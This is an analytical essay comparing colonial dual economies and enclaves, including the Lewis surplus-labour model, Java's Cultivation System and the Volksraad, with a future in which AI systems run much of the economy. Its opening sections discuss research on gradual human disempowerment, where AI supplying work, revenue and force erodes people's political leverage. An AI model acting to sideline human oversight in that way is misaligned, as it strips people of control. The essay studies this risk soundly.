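# Dual Economies and Enclaves as Precedents for Human-Run Sectors Beside an AI-Run Economy

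## What is a dual economy, and why compare one with human-run sectors beside AI-run ones?

A dual economy is one country with two sectors that differ sharply in technology, productivity and pay. People and capital move between them only to a limited extent. The Dutch economist Julius Herman Boeke introduced the idea to describe colonies where a modern export business existed beside an older village economy. The most familiar description comes from W. Arthur Lewis's 1954 paper *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*. Lewis described a few plantations full of costly equipment "surrounded by a sea of peasants". Mines and power stations stood next to work done with the crudest techniques, and a handful of smart shops stood next to crowds of petty traders. One or two towns had running water and fine buildings, and people drifted into them from villages that seemed to belong to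 a different planet.

The traditional sector of such a country is the older, less productive one, usually peasant farming, crafts or petty trade. The modern sector uses large amounts of capital and newer technology, as in mines, plantations, factories or state industry. Lewis separated the two by capital alone. His capitalist sector uses reproducible capital (machines, buildings and other things that people can make more of), and his subsistence sector is everything else. Ownership doesn't matter, so a Soviet state factory is modern in the same sense as a Dutch sugar mill. The word "traditional" is slightly misleading, since the sector includes dock porters and street traders in growing cities as well as farmers. Workers often move between the sectors, but capital moves less easily. In the poor countries Lewis described, a merchant could borrow at low interest and a peasant could not.

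An enclave is a modern sector with few links to the surrounding economy. It sells its output abroad and often sends its profits abroad too. *Encore for the Enclave* (Phelps, Atienza and Arias, 2015), a study of mining in northern Chile, defines it as a bounded territory that depends on one or a few large firms, specialises heavily in one activity, and uses the local economy mainly for a few inputs. *Extractive industries* (Addison and Roe, 2024) adds that mines and oil and gas fields typically use equipment too specialised for a poor country to make, and create few local jobs because output per worker is so high. Distance can weaken local links further, as in Mozambique, where the new offshore gas lies 2,000 kilometres from the capital.

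An enclave can make a country look rich while most people in it stay poor. Equatorial Guinea, historically a large oil producer, ranks as an upper-middle-income country, yet three-quarters of its roughly 1.5 million people are poor because, according to Addison and Roe, the elite captured and squandered much of the oil revenue. In Australia, Canada and Norway, by contrast, mining and oil supported a wide range of other businesses. Phelps and colleagues point out that an enclave which brings lasting local development stops being an enclave, so the term describes one end of a scale, where an industry does little for local development. A mine that hires half a district and a gas platform that hires almost nobody may both belong to foreigners and export everything they produce, but their neighbours are in very different positions, because the mine's owners have a reason to care whether local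 people turn up for work.

### The question about AI

Suppose AI systems, whoever owns them, do nearly all the work and make most operating decisions in a large part of the economy (the AI-run economy). Suppose also that AI-run firms outcompete human-run ones wherever they compete on equal terms, but that some human-run sectors survive, where people still do the work and make the decisions although AI could do so more cheaply. These sectors might survive because the law reserves certain jobs for people, a government subsidises them, or customers prefer a human. Would the people in these sectors still influence how society is governed?

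People in a subsidised sector could live comfortably for decades and still have no say over the subsidy.

Writers on AI already use a two-sector picture, though mostly for another purpose. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify such economies by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by permeability, meaning how far events on one side of the boundary affect the other. On the current path, they expect an unplanned and highly permeable one. If the boundary were fully permeable, there would be no second economy, only AI agents taking part in the existing one. Much of their concern is contagion, as when automated trading apparently set off the "flash crash" of 2010, and they also worry that people with better agents will get better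 deals. Both are good reasons to care about the boundary, but keeping a crash from spreading does not settle who makes the rules on either side.

Researchers disagree about whether people would keep political control if AI ran much of the economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states and markets have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without people's labour, taxes and military service. If AI supplies the work, the revenue and the force, they expect formal controls such as voting to weaken as well, even if nobody abolishes them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, takes the opposite view in defending a corporate form for AI agents against the charge that it would hasten this outcome. It argues that the remedy is political, and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate even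 if AIs control much of the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues remark that the protection people get from being needed is hard to recognise because "we have never seen its absence". This is true of humanity as a whole but much less true of particular groups, which is the main reason to look at dual economies. Villagers in colonial Java lived beside sugar factories, Africans in the reserves of southern Africa beside gold mines, and Soviet peasants beside state industry. In each place the people who ran the richer sector wanted some things from the poorer one and could do without others, so the protection was partly absent. Historians have studied these cases closely. Kulveit and colleagues use similar precedents themselves, citing oil-funded states, which can ignore citizens whose taxes they do not need, and the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever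 but marginal within modern states.

### Voice, leverage and exit

Political voice is a group's ability to shape the decisions that bind it. The evidence for it is the group's formal representation and how taxes, prices, land law and public spending affect the group.

The term "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and the State* distinguished two active responses to discontent with an organisation: voice, which is staying and complaining in the hope of improvement, and exit, which is leaving and taking one's business elsewhere. Political scientists have since argued over how the two relate. According to *Taking Voice Seriously*, the most prominent attempts to model Hirschman's scheme conclude that exit is the ultimate source of influence, so citizens who cannot leave have no power however loudly they complain. *Taking Voice Seriously* disputes this conclusion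 because Hirschman valued voice as the more direct way for citizens to influence states. Defining voice as having leverage, or something to threaten with, would settle the dispute by accident, since no historical group could then have one without the other. It is therefore better to treat voice, leverage and the exit option as three separate things.

A group has leverage when it can withhold something others need, such as labour, food, land, taxes, votes or military service. Striking miners have leverage if the owners cannot replace them.

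An exit option is a way to live acceptably without dealing with the modern sector or the state. Lewis's example is a peasant with his own land, who will not leave the family farm for a wage worth less than what he could consume by staying.

An exit option and leverage do not always go together. A self-sufficient farmer in a remote valley has an exit option but perhaps no leverage, since nobody would notice if he stopped dealing with them. A landless miner may have leverage but no exit option, because his strike hurts the owners but leaves him hungry within weeks. An exit option is also easier to lose than it looks. Lewis noted that once the farmer has to pay rent, his net earnings depend on the landlord, and in a crowded country the rent will probably rise until it leaves him only a conventional level of subsistence. Land and tax law therefore largely determines who has an exit option, and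 people without voice do not write that law.

Being needed gives a group leverage only if it can also refuse, which further complicates any simple reading of Kulveit and colleagues. Lewis wrote that every imperial power in Africa had impoverished the subsistence economy by taking land, demanding forced labour, or imposing taxes that drove people to work for capitalist employers. Colonial governments coerced people in these ways because employers needed their labour. Whether that need also gave Africans any bargaining power depended on whether they could hold out.

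Three questions, then, put cases as unlike as Java and the Soviet Union on a common footing:

- What did the modern sector need from the older one? Labour is the obvious candidate, but it might be food, land, revenue or soldiers, or nothing.
- What formal representation did the older sector have? This covers votes and seats, and also councils or chiefs with legal powers, if they answered to the people they spoke for.
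- What did policy do to it? Here the evidence is who paid the taxes, who set farm prices, who could own land, and where public money went.

The answers bear on the disagreement about AI. If formal rights are enough, groups with votes should fare reasonably well under government policy even when the modern sector doesn't need them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, policy on land, prices and budgets should shift against such groups even though they can still vote. Groups without votes should also sometimes win concessions if their cooperation is hard to replace.

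A government's kind treatment of a group is weak evidence that the group has a voice in policy, because the government may subsidise it for reasons of its own and stop when those reasons lapse. Cases where the group and the modern sector had incompatible aims, and one had to give way, show more about whether the group has a voice.

### How much a few cases can show

A historical comparison can be useful for thinking about AI even when the cases differ as much as a sugar factory and an AI system. AI policy researchers have faced the same objection about dissimilarity when drawing comparisons with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that much of their value, including the concepts and warnings they drew from it, did not depend on close similarity. One of the studies examines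 the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and the study concludes that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This conclusion depends very little on how similar the two technologies are. Hatz adds that differences can also be informative, since it is useful to learn why an old arrangement would fail for AI.

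*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similarly modest comparison. It draws on how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data, but says it is not suggesting that AI must follow the same path or that AI companies have the same motives.

Dual economies can be useful in a limited way, by showing which kinds of dependence protected people, which did not, and the steps by which protected groups lost that protection. If a mechanism depended on the need for human labour, we can then ask what would remain of it without that need.

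Precedents cannot prove that the same thing will happen again. Hatz repeats the standard warnings about reasoning from them: history offers no direct counterfactuals, the number of cases is tiny (often one), and the records may be biased. A less obvious problem is how researchers choose their cases, which Geddes (1990) shows clearly in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth in poor countries kept studying the same five successes: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had repressed or co-opted their workers during the boom, so many scholars concluded that controlling labour helps growth.

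To know whether labour repression mattered for growth, one must also check whether slow-growing countries had less of it. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions, legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or under complete state control, or very severe violence against workers) and compared the scores with growth in output per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression appeared to account for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it appeared to account for only 7 per cent, and higher repression scores went with slightly slower growth. Geddes cautioned that so simple a test could not refute the theory, but it did remove the evidence that had made the theory look obvious.

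The same mistake is easy to make with dual economies, because many of the famous ones are famous for dispossession or hunger. Suppose someone collects six peasantries that suffered badly and finds that none of them had any leverage. That finding is compatible with a world full of groups that also had no leverage but did fine and were never written about. A partial remedy is to look for cases likely to contradict the theory, such as farmers in rich countries, who are a small share of the workforce but receive government subsidies, and groups that began in control of a state and then lost their economic weight. It also helps to define the outcome in advance. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, treats the bias as a real danger but notes that arguments about it can get bogged down in misunderstandings over the dependent variable, the outcome that the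 cases are supposed to explain. In this comparison that outcome is political voice, and neither income nor survival can substitute for it.

Even a well-chosen set would contain perhaps a dozen cases, most of which began in conquest or under dictatorship. Where an army had already taken the land, it is hard to tell how much of the inhabitants' later silence came from economic weakness and how much from defeat. Citizens of a democracy facing an AI-run economy would instead start with votes, property and a state that is at least nominally theirs. The few historical groups that started from a similar position therefore deserve more weight than their number suggests.

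## How does the Lewis model explain who gains from a poor traditional sector?

Lewis wanted to explain how a country that saves 4 or 5 per cent of its income comes to save 12 to 15 per cent. He argued that nearly all saving comes out of profits, and that profits can grow very fast in a poor country because employers can keep hiring without raising wages. Employers therefore profit from the poverty of the people they recruit. Lewis spent only a few paragraphs on this consequence, but it is the part of his model that bears most directly on political voice.

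### The model step by step

The model starts from surplus labour, meaning that more people offer to work at the going wage than modern employers want to hire. Lewis found such people on family farms too small to keep everyone busy, on the docks, behind market stalls and in domestic service, which employed 16 per cent of the population of Barbados. If some of them left, the rest could cover for them by working harder. He thought the assumption fitted Egypt, India and Jamaica, but did not apply it to Britain or to the parts of Africa where men were in short supply.

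The modern sector's wage depends on what workers could live on if they stayed in the traditional sector. Members of a farming family share the harvest, so each consumes roughly the farm's average product, even if an extra worker adds almost nothing to it. A modern employer has to pay more than that average, and Lewis put the usual gap at 30 per cent or more. Part of the gap only covers the higher cost of living in towns. The rest may compensate workers for a more regimented life, reflect the greater usefulness of experienced workers, or follow from custom.

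Employers then hire until the marginal product, the output that one more worker adds, falls to the wage. The output left after they pay wages is the capitalist surplus.

Suppose subsistence earnings are 100, so the wage is 130, and the marginal product of the L-th worker is 330 minus L. Employers hire until 330 − L = 130, which gives 200 workers. They make about 200 on the first worker and nothing on the last, or 100 on average, so the surplus is 20,000.

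Capitalists reinvest the surplus, and the new machines raise the marginal product to 380 minus L. Employment grows to 250 and the surplus to 31,250, but the wage is still 130. The surplus has risen from about 43 to 49 per cent of the modern sector's output. The workers' only gain is 50 more jobs that pay somewhat better than farm work.

This goes on until the turning point, when surplus labour runs out and employers have to bid against one another for workers. Population growth can delay the turning point, but Lewis thought investment could usually create jobs faster than the population grew. If investing 3 per cent of national income creates work for 1 per cent more people, investing 12 per cent can create enough work for a population growing by 4 per cent a year. Employers can also delay the turning point by bringing in immigrants or investing in countries that still have surplus labour.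 Lewis observed that trade unions were quick to restrict immigration but much slower to control the export of capital.

### Why employers prefer poor neighbours

Wages can also rise long before the turning point if the traditional sector becomes more productive. If employers still have the original machines and better seeds raise subsistence earnings from 100 to 150, the wage rises to 195 and employment falls to 135. Employers lose more than half their surplus, which drops to about 9,100, because of a change outside their own businesses.

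| | Subsistence earnings | Wage | Employment | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 130 | 200 | 20,000 |
| After reinvestment | 100 | 130 | 250 | 31,250 |
| Peasants become more productive | 150 | 195 | 135 | about 9,100 |
| Peasants lose land | 80 | 104 | 226 | about 25,500 |

Everybody else in the example is better off. The 135 remaining workers earn 65 more each, and the 65 who lose their jobs go home to earn 150, up from 130. But the smaller surplus means less investment later. Lewis accepted this trade-off when he wrote that a state ruled by peasants might be happy and prosperous but would probably not accumulate capital so quickly.

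If A is the first number in the marginal product formula and s is subsistence earnings, the surplus is ½(A − 1.3s)². Each small rise in s costs employers 1.3 times that rise for every worker they employ. This supports Lewis's political remark that employers who recruit from the subsistence sector gain directly when its people stay unproductive. He expected plantation owners with influence in government to oppose land settlement and to do nothing to expand the services that teach peasants about new seeds and methods.

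The same arithmetic applies to Lewis's list of what imperial powers did in Africa (taking land, demanding forced labour, imposing taxes). The last row of the table shows the effect of a government taking enough land to cut subsistence earnings to 80. Employers gain as much as they would from machines that raised the marginal product by 26 at every level of employment, without buying any machines. Taxes work differently. A farmer who grows food for his own family has no cash, so a cash tax forces him to earn a wage even if he would rather stay at home. With forced labour, employers don't need to offer a wage that attracts workers.

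A modern sector can thus grow through investment or through dispossession, and employment figures alone do not show which. Wages are a better guide, since in the example they hold steady with investment and fall with dispossession.

The peasants in this model have an exit option but very little leverage, because anyone who turns down a job is easy to replace. The wage stays at 130 only because people can live on 100 without taking a job, so employers who need labour have a motive to destroy the exit option. Employers who needed no local workers would lack that motive, though they might still want the land.

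The employers' interest changes if they also need the peasants' food. People buy only a little more food when it gets cheaper, so a larger harvest can lower the price by a greater percentage than it raises output. Cheaper food then reduces manufacturers' wage costs, so they gain when peasants are more productive. Lewis doubted that prices would usually fall that far, because demand for food would be growing too. The capitalists' next best option was to let farmers grow more and take the extra from them. This happened in Japan between 1880 and 1910, when farm productivity doubled and higher rents and taxes diverted a large part of the gain into investment.

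A government that owns the factories, which Lewis calls a "state capitalist", can accumulate capital faster than a private owner because it can invest both the profits of the modern sector and whatever it can tax or force out of the traditional one. A government that nationalises industry therefore takes on the private owner's motive for keeping peasants poor, and it also has the power to tax them.

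Some of the gain goes abroad. Lewis imagined a rich country where a day's work produces 3 units of food or 3 of steel, and a poor one where it produces 1 of food or 1 of rubber. If rubber workers become three times as productive, their wage is still worth 1 unit of food, because that is what the farms they came from provide. Rubber becomes cheaper, so a unit of steel buys three times as much of it. If the farms became three times as productive instead, the poor country's wages would catch up with the rich country's. Lewis used this to explain why sugar workers still went barefoot and lived in shacks, although output per acre had roughly trebled in 75 years. Most of the benefit had gone to the industrial countries that bought the sugar.

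### Was the labour really surplus?

Economists have argued about this since the model appeared, partly because Lewis wrote that the marginal product of labour in large parts of these economies was "negligible, zero, or even negative". Theodore Schultz tested this claim using the influenza pandemic of 1918, which he estimated had cut India's farm workforce by about 8 per cent while leaving land and animals untouched. If those workers had been surplus, the survivors should have sown as much land as before. Schultz compared the area sown in ten provinces in 1916–17 and 1919–20, found that it had fallen, and concluded that the data gave hardly any support to the idea of a zero marginal product.

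The test is weaker than it looks. The sown area fell most sharply in 1918–19, from 265 million acres before the pandemic to 228 million, but the monsoon also failed that year, and Jamhoor's *Pandemics and Hunger* points out that the drought struck the same regions as the virus. Amartya Sen objected that influenza hit some families far harder than others. An epidemic may leave no one on a farm to do the work of those who died, whereas a factory that recruits one son from each of many farms leaves his brothers to do his. Sen also thought a year was too short for land to pass to people who could farm it. In 2016, Dave Donaldson and Daniel Keniston found that survivors had quickly brought the extra land into use with no loss of yield.

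*Labor Surplus Revisited* (Ranis, 2012) calls the dispute over whether surplus labour adds exactly zero to output a "red herring". The model only needs people in the traditional sector to add less to output than they receive from it, and their earnings to lag well behind productivity as it rises. *The Micro-foundations of Dual Economy Models* (Wang and Piesse, 2010) distinguishes "absolute" surplus labour, which adds nothing, from "relative" surplus labour, which adds something but less than its own income. Ranis helped develop the model and is partisan on this point, but Lewis's original article also said that the exact figure was not of fundamental importance.

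A more recent experiment tested whether employers can hire more people without paying more. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021), in *Labor Rationing*, gave month-long outside jobs to 24 per cent of the labour force in Indian local labour markets. In the lean months, wages did not change, and total employment stayed the same because other workers replaced those who had left. In the peak months, wages rose immediately. At least in these villages, then, surplus labour exists but is seasonal. A labourer who refuses work therefore has no leverage in a lean month but may have quite a lot at harvest time.

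Basu's *A Theory of Surplus Labour* explains how output might even rise when workers leave. Where wages are so low that labourers are malnourished, a smaller workforce earns more, eats better and works more productively. But no individual landlord who hires by the day has a reason to raise pay, because the better-fed labourer may work for someone else the next day. In this case, low pay can persist without benefiting landlords as a group, which limits Lewis's claim about their interests.

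### What the model leaves out

Coercion is a more serious problem for anyone using the model to study politics. In the model, workers leave the farm because other jobs pay 30 per cent more. Lewis mentions force only in passing, and his examples come from Africa, where he said male labour was scarce in places. Governments there had to create a pool of surplus workers for settlers and mine owners, as Giovanni Arrighi later argued in a critique based on Rhodesia. Where that is right, the model starts after the decisive political event, which was the creation of the surplus.

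Critics also complained that two sectors were too few, or that Lewis had favoured industry over farming. Kirkpatrick and Barrientos (2004) report in *The Lewis Model After Fifty Years* that he replied in part by asking them to reread the article, since he had never divided the economy into industry and agriculture or into town and country. By 1979 he was calling the sectors "modern" and "traditional" and had dropped the phrase "surplus labour" because it "causes emotional distress".

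Lewis had more trouble explaining wages. In several labour-rich countries, urban pay had risen much faster than his model implied, which he called the real theoretical puzzle of the period. He argued that unions and large employers, who had little to fear from small competitors, could restrict recruitment and push up pay. Some workers can evidently bargain for higher pay even when many others want their jobs, provided they can keep those others from being hired.

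Critics also attacked Lewis's assumption that capitalists reinvest their surplus. This assumption matters most in an enclave. If the owners of a mine send their profits abroad, employment may not grow and the turning point may never arrive, but the owners still have just as much interest in cheap labour. The traditional sector then suffers the harms Lewis described without the eventual rise in wages that was supposed to justify them.

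### Temin's American dual economy

Lewis was pleased when other economists applied his model to post-war Europe. The economic historian Peter Temin applied it to the United States in *The American Dual Economy* (2015). His upper sector, which he calls FTE, for finance, technology and electronics, contains about 30 per cent of the population, roughly the share with college degrees. The other 70 per cent belong to a low-wage sector that sells it services such as cleaning, driving and fast food. According to an IMF review (2017) of Temin's later book, pre-tax incomes grew by 1 per cent for the bottom half of Americans between 1980 and 2014, and by 205 per cent for the top 1 per cent.

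People cross from the low-wage sector to the FTE sector through education, and Temin argues that the FTE sector has largely stopped paying for good public schools and universities. Its members have much more political power but are mostly unaware of how the other 70 per cent live, and the very richest would rather cut their taxes than deal with social problems. Race helps keep this arrangement in place. Politicians present programmes for the poor as programmes for black Americans, which hides the problems of low-wage whites. Black Americans would make up less than a fifth of the low-wage sector even if all of them belonged to it.

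Temin also describes a much cruder kind of exclusion. In the first half of the twentieth century, few black Southerners could vote, and Southern members of Congress kept farm and domestic workers, many of them black, out of federal welfare programmes.

The economist David Ruccio (2017) uses the Lewis model and much the same statistics as Temin to explain American inequality, but he interprets the model very differently and draws radically different policy conclusions. Temin's account also calls for caution because the boundary between the sectors is blurry. He puts Arizona's 2015 Teacher of the Year, who has a master's degree, in the low-wage sector. The mechanism has also changed. Lewis's planters gain directly when peasants stay unproductive, because the planters recruit from them. American technology firms would presumably like more graduates to choose from, so bad schools look more like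 the result of indifference and a wish for lower taxes than of an interest in keeping people unskilled.

The low-wage sector is also a large majority in a country with elections, so Temin's claim that it has little influence is important if true. His account of a 1978 labour law bill is better evidence for this than stagnant pay, because he attributes low wages partly to trade, immigration and technology. The bill proposed modest technical changes that would have preserved the existing system of union rights, and it passed the House of Representatives by 257 votes to 163. Business groups campaigned against it, and their allies in the Senate defeated it with a filibuster, although it probably had majority support there.

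## Were Java's villages separate from the colonial export economy, or shaped by it?

Boeke based the idea of the dual economy on Java, the most populous island of the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia). He thought Javanese villagers stayed poor largely because their wants differed from those of Europeans. His critics replied that the villagers wanted much the same things but were too poor and insecure to pursue them. Historians have added that the Dutch spent some forty years making many villagers grow sugar. The dispute matters for political voice because a village might at least have been able to withdraw from the export economy if its own economy was separate, but not if it had to supply a sugar factory.

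### Boeke's villagers and Furnivall's marketplace

Late nineteenth-century Dutch economists expected free enterprise to enrich Javanese peasants as well as European planters, because the peasants would copy the planters and grow crops for the world market. By about 1900 the authorities admitted that welfare in the colony was declining. Boeke responded, as Wertheim explains in *Economy, Dual*, that classical economics did not apply to tropical colonies. In his 1910 dissertation he argued that economic needs drove people in the West, while social needs, such as standing in the village, guided Javanese peasants. On this view, higher pay might lead people to work less, because they would stop once they had enough.

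Boeke also thought that the arrival of fully grown capitalism from outside prevented villagers from gradually developing their own. In his view, political independence would not help, because a native capitalist was as remote from the peasants as a foreign one.

His advice to governments changed more than his theory. In 1910 he distrusted wealthy villagers as agents of progress and expected that helping them would make the rich richer and the poor poorer. By 1927, after a long stay in the colony, he wanted officials to concentrate on these same villagers, patiently and one at a time. He abandoned this approach in his books of 1946 and 1953. He argued that any extra output in a place as crowded as Java would only feed extra people, so he declared mass poverty there unchangeable and recommended spiritual values instead. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz remarked that this meant plain living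 for the masses and "high living and plain thinking" for the elite.

Boeke's first opinion has held up best. In the early 1950s the sociologist H. ten Dam studied a village in western Java where the government's farm advisers dealt personally only with the large landowners, about 1.5 per cent of the villagers, who got most of the benefit. Some smaller independent farmers tried to copy them, but the two groups together made up no more than a tenth of the village, and everyone else had too little land to do the same.

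J. S. Furnivall, a British colonial official who had worked in Burma, described the separation without a special theory of how peasants think. In *Plural Economy*, Furnivall (1939) defined a plural society as two or more social orders living side by side in one political unit without mingling. Europeans, Chinese and Javanese kept their own religions and languages, did different kinds of work, and met only in the marketplace. He saw the same pattern in independent Siam, South Africa, the United States and even Ireland, where religion divided people of much the same race and language.

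Peasants and the buyers of their crops traded on unequal terms. The Dutch economist J. van Gelderen pointed out that the buyer usually knew more about prices and could go to several markets, while the peasant often needed money so urgently that the sale was in effect forced.

### Did the villagers want something different?

Economists found Boeke's theory easy to attack. P. Hennipman rejected its distinction between economic and non-economic needs as untenable. Agronomists who knew the Dutch countryside recognised much of the behaviour Boeke called "Eastern" in Dutch farmers. Boeke had compared the Java he knew with an imaginary West where people made perfectly rational economic choices.

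In the 1950s, the development economist Benjamin Higgins argued instead that technology divides the two sectors, and he expected to find this split in every underdeveloped country, whatever its culture. His view is close to Lewis's, and it implies that a villager with better equipment and cheaper credit would behave much like anyone else.

The most useful reply came from inside the colony, in a 1941 paper by Van der Kolff, professor of economics at the law school in Batavia (now Jakarta), which Booth discusses in *The plural economy and its legacy in Asia*. Van der Kolff accepted that many Javanese planned only for the short term and avoided risky investments, but argued that they did so because they were poor, badly informed and insecure. Some even sold their rice before it was ripe, which makes sense for a family that cannot wait for the harvest.

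The two explanations are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone, and at least one economist has held both. According to *Development and Equality* (1981), D. H. Penny sometimes described Javanese peasants as having a settled idea of what was "enough". At other times he thought they had learned to associate new crops with disaster because of colonial policy, unstable markets and erratic governments after independence. Only the second explanation predicts that farmers would change their ways if conditions became safer.

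Villagers' responses to economic opportunities support Van der Kolff's view. By the early twentieth century farmers in many parts of Java sold almost half their output, and thousands of Javanese were leaving for wage work on Sumatra and Borneo. In 1930 about a third of the island's indigenous workers had jobs outside agriculture. Furnivall himself observed that a man might pawn his wife's bangles to make the first payment on a motor bus. Some of this was desperation, since land was running short, but villagers who responded by finding other work were hardly indifferent to economic needs.

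Booth also argues that the ethnic division of labour was fairly new. Between about 1450 and 1680, Southeast Asia had large trading cities where local people mixed freely with foreign merchants, and these cities held a larger share of the population than cities in northern Europe did. The Dutch destroyed some of these ports, and others withdrew from world trade. In the seventeenth century the Dutch in Batavia also began tax farming, selling the right to collect taxes, often to Chinese merchants. Several native rulers later copied them because the system gave commercial power to people who could not threaten their position. Indigenous enterprise survived best in remote regions without tax farming.

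British officials in Malaya tried to keep villagers apart from the export economy. From 1913 they reserved land for Malays, partly to stop foreign planters from buying it, and from 1917 they could forbid crops other than rice on it. They even took back land on which Malays were growing rubber, although rubber paid better than rice. Malays refused wage work because they had enough land to earn more as farmers, and using this exit option gave them a reputation for idleness.

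### The Cultivation System

From the early 1830s to the 1870s, the colonial government forced Javanese peasants, mainly along the northern coast, to grow export crops under what it called the Cultivation System. At its peak, the system supplied over a third of the Dutch government's revenue. *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2017) is the fullest recent study of the system's sugar branch.

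Raw cane is heavy and needs refining soon after harvest, so it had to grow close to a factory. The Dutch gave each of 94 water-powered factories a catchment area with a radius of four to seven kilometres and made every village inside it take part. A village was supposed to use at most one-fifth of its land for cane, but the share was often much higher. Private entrepreneurs ran the factories and had to sell their best sugar to the government. By the 1860s more than 2.5 million people worked in the factories or carried cane and firewood to them, some under compulsion and a growing number for wages.

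The modern sector therefore needed both the villagers' land and their labour. This gave the villagers little bargaining power, because the Dutch used force at the start. Landless peasants customarily worked for landowning households, so a factory owner in 1830 could not simply recruit them. Java at this point looked more like the parts of Africa where governments coerced people into the workforce than like Lewis's world of surplus labour.

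The Dutch had too few officials to manage thousands of villages, so they turned the village heads into their agents. The heads gained much more control over land and labour. They decided which fields would grow cane and who would work them, collected the land tax, and received payments in proportion to the village's output. Heads had traditionally served limited terms and needed the landholders' consent. Dutch officials increasingly installed men they liked and resisted rotation, and a reform of 1854 made the office hereditary. Villagers who objected to how much cane they had to grow would have had to complain to the head, whose income rose with the amount grown. Governments in South Africa later used chiefs in a similar way.

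The villages did get some cash, since crop payments often exceeded the land tax. But the government taxed cane land at the highest rate, and village heads distributed the payments.

Scholars dispute how the burden fell within the village. Geertz argued in 1963 that villagers had shared both the burden and the land. As the population grew, he argued, people devised ever more complicated tenancies and work arrangements so that everyone could get some living from the same fields. He called this wider process "agricultural involution" and its result "shared poverty". In Japan, by contrast, the number of people in farming stayed roughly constant, so rising output could make them better off. Geertz blamed colonial rule more than Boeke had, but he still portrayed the villagers as unusually egalitarian.

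The historian R. E. Elson accepted that more land had passed into village ownership but thought this mainly strengthened the village heads, who controlled it. By 1857 officials held 20 per cent of the irrigated land in Probolinggo, a sugar-growing centre, and in Kedu village chiefs had taken over more than half the land. Elson's account fits the incentives better, since the Dutch paid heads to command land. Modern data also offer little support for Geertz. Dell and Olken found that farmland is, if anything, distributed slightly more unequally today in the villages that had to grow cane, though the difference is not statistically significant.

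### What the sugar factories left behind

Dell and Olken wanted to measure the system's long-run effects on these places, which is difficult because the Dutch did not choose factory sites at random. But many points along Java's rivers would have been equally suitable, and once one factory occupied a site, the next had to stand some distance away. Dell and Olken therefore generated 1,000 alternative layouts of the 94 factories, moving each factory 5 to 20 kilometres along the river to a place with enough suitable land and keeping the imaginary factories properly spaced. If living near a real factory predicts outcomes much more strongly than living near an imaginary one, geography is probably not the reason.

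Dell and Olken used a second comparison to isolate the effect of forced cultivation. In the 1850s, a Dutch commission had listed by hand the villages that supplied each factory. Dell and Olken matched this list to modern maps and compared villages just inside the catchment boundaries with villages just outside, allowing for distance to the factory.

| Outcome in recent decades | Near an old factory, compared with places farther away | Inside a catchment area, compared with just outside |
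|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | about 14% higher (about 9% after subtracting the average for imaginary sites) | no significant difference |
| Schooling | 0.75 to 1.25 more years | 0.24 more years |
| Men working in agriculture | 20 to 25 percentage points fewer | 4 points fewer |
| Men working in manufacturing | about 6 points more | 3 points more |
| Land owned by the village | not the focus of this comparison | 10 to 15% more |

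The first column excludes old factories that have a modern sugar factory nearby, so the sugar industry's survival does not explain the results. Dell and Olken point instead to the roads and railways the Dutch built to carry sugar to the ports, and to the low-grade sugar that factories sold locally. Food businesses probably settled nearby to use this sugar and stayed after the sugar factories closed. In the villages that grew cane, income from public land may have helped to pay for schools, since late colonial villages had to build the school before the government would help with a teacher. This explanation is plausible, but the data provide no direct test of it.

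Other forced-labour systems left poverty behind. Spanish officials in Peru marched conscripts to the silver mines of Potosí, which exported raw silver and needed little local processing. Settlers also seized land in the conscripts' home region, which is still poorer as a result. In the Congo, the colonisers forced people to gather wild rubber after the inflatable tyre raised demand. They expected plantations elsewhere to bring the price down within years, so they took what they could quickly and built very little. Java's sugar needed processing in local factories, which gave the Dutch a reason to invest. The sugar industry therefore had many more links to the local economy than a Potosí mine, even though its best product and much of its revenue went to Europe.

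These findings do not measure how the system affected the people who lived under it. Dell and Olken write that it plausibly did them great harm, and Olken insists in MIT's *The complex effects of colonial rule in Indonesia* that the study does not present colonial rule as a net good for people at the time. The study also cannot show how Java would have developed without the Dutch, because it compares one part of a colonised island with another. It follows places rather than families, so the people who now shop and go to school near an old factory may not be descended from those who carried its firewood. Evidence that a railway helped a village a century later does not show that the villagers of 1850 had any say in its route.

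### The Volksraad

The Javanese had no formal say in the colony's central government, and the Dutch introduced, ran and eventually abolished the Cultivation System without giving them a vote. When the Dutch parliament debated a new basic law for the colony in the early 1850s, one member called the colony's people incapable of self-government, and nobody in the general debate disagreed.

The first central council with Indonesian members, the Volksraad (People's Council), met in May 1918, decades after forced sugar growing had ended. The Dutch Crown appointed the chairman, the governor-general appointed half of the other 38 members, and members of local councils elected the rest. Fifteen seats went to Indonesians and 20 to Europeans, and most of the elected Indonesians were government officials. In 1923, 1,127 men could vote in Volksraad elections, some of whom the governor-general had appointed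 to their local councils. Even to vote for a local council, an Indonesian man needed an income of at least 600 guilders a year, which must have excluded almost every peasant.

At first, the council could only advise. The governor-general had to consult it on some subjects, such as compulsory military service, but could ignore its advice. According to Indonesia-Dutch Colonial Heritage, a history website, he set the budget provisionally on the council's advice, and the Dutch parliament then made the final decision.

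Plans for conscription may have hastened the creation of the council, though the reform may have been coming anyway. During the First World War the Dutch considered conscripting Indonesians to defend the colony, and the nationalist organisations Budi Utomo and Sarekat Islam argued that a representative body should come first. Several historians think this gave Indonesians leverage. But a Dutch minister had already proposed a similar council in 1913, and members of parliament who supported the 1916 law denied any connection with conscription. The Dutch dropped the plan for a militia after the war, so any leverage it gave Indonesians was temporary.

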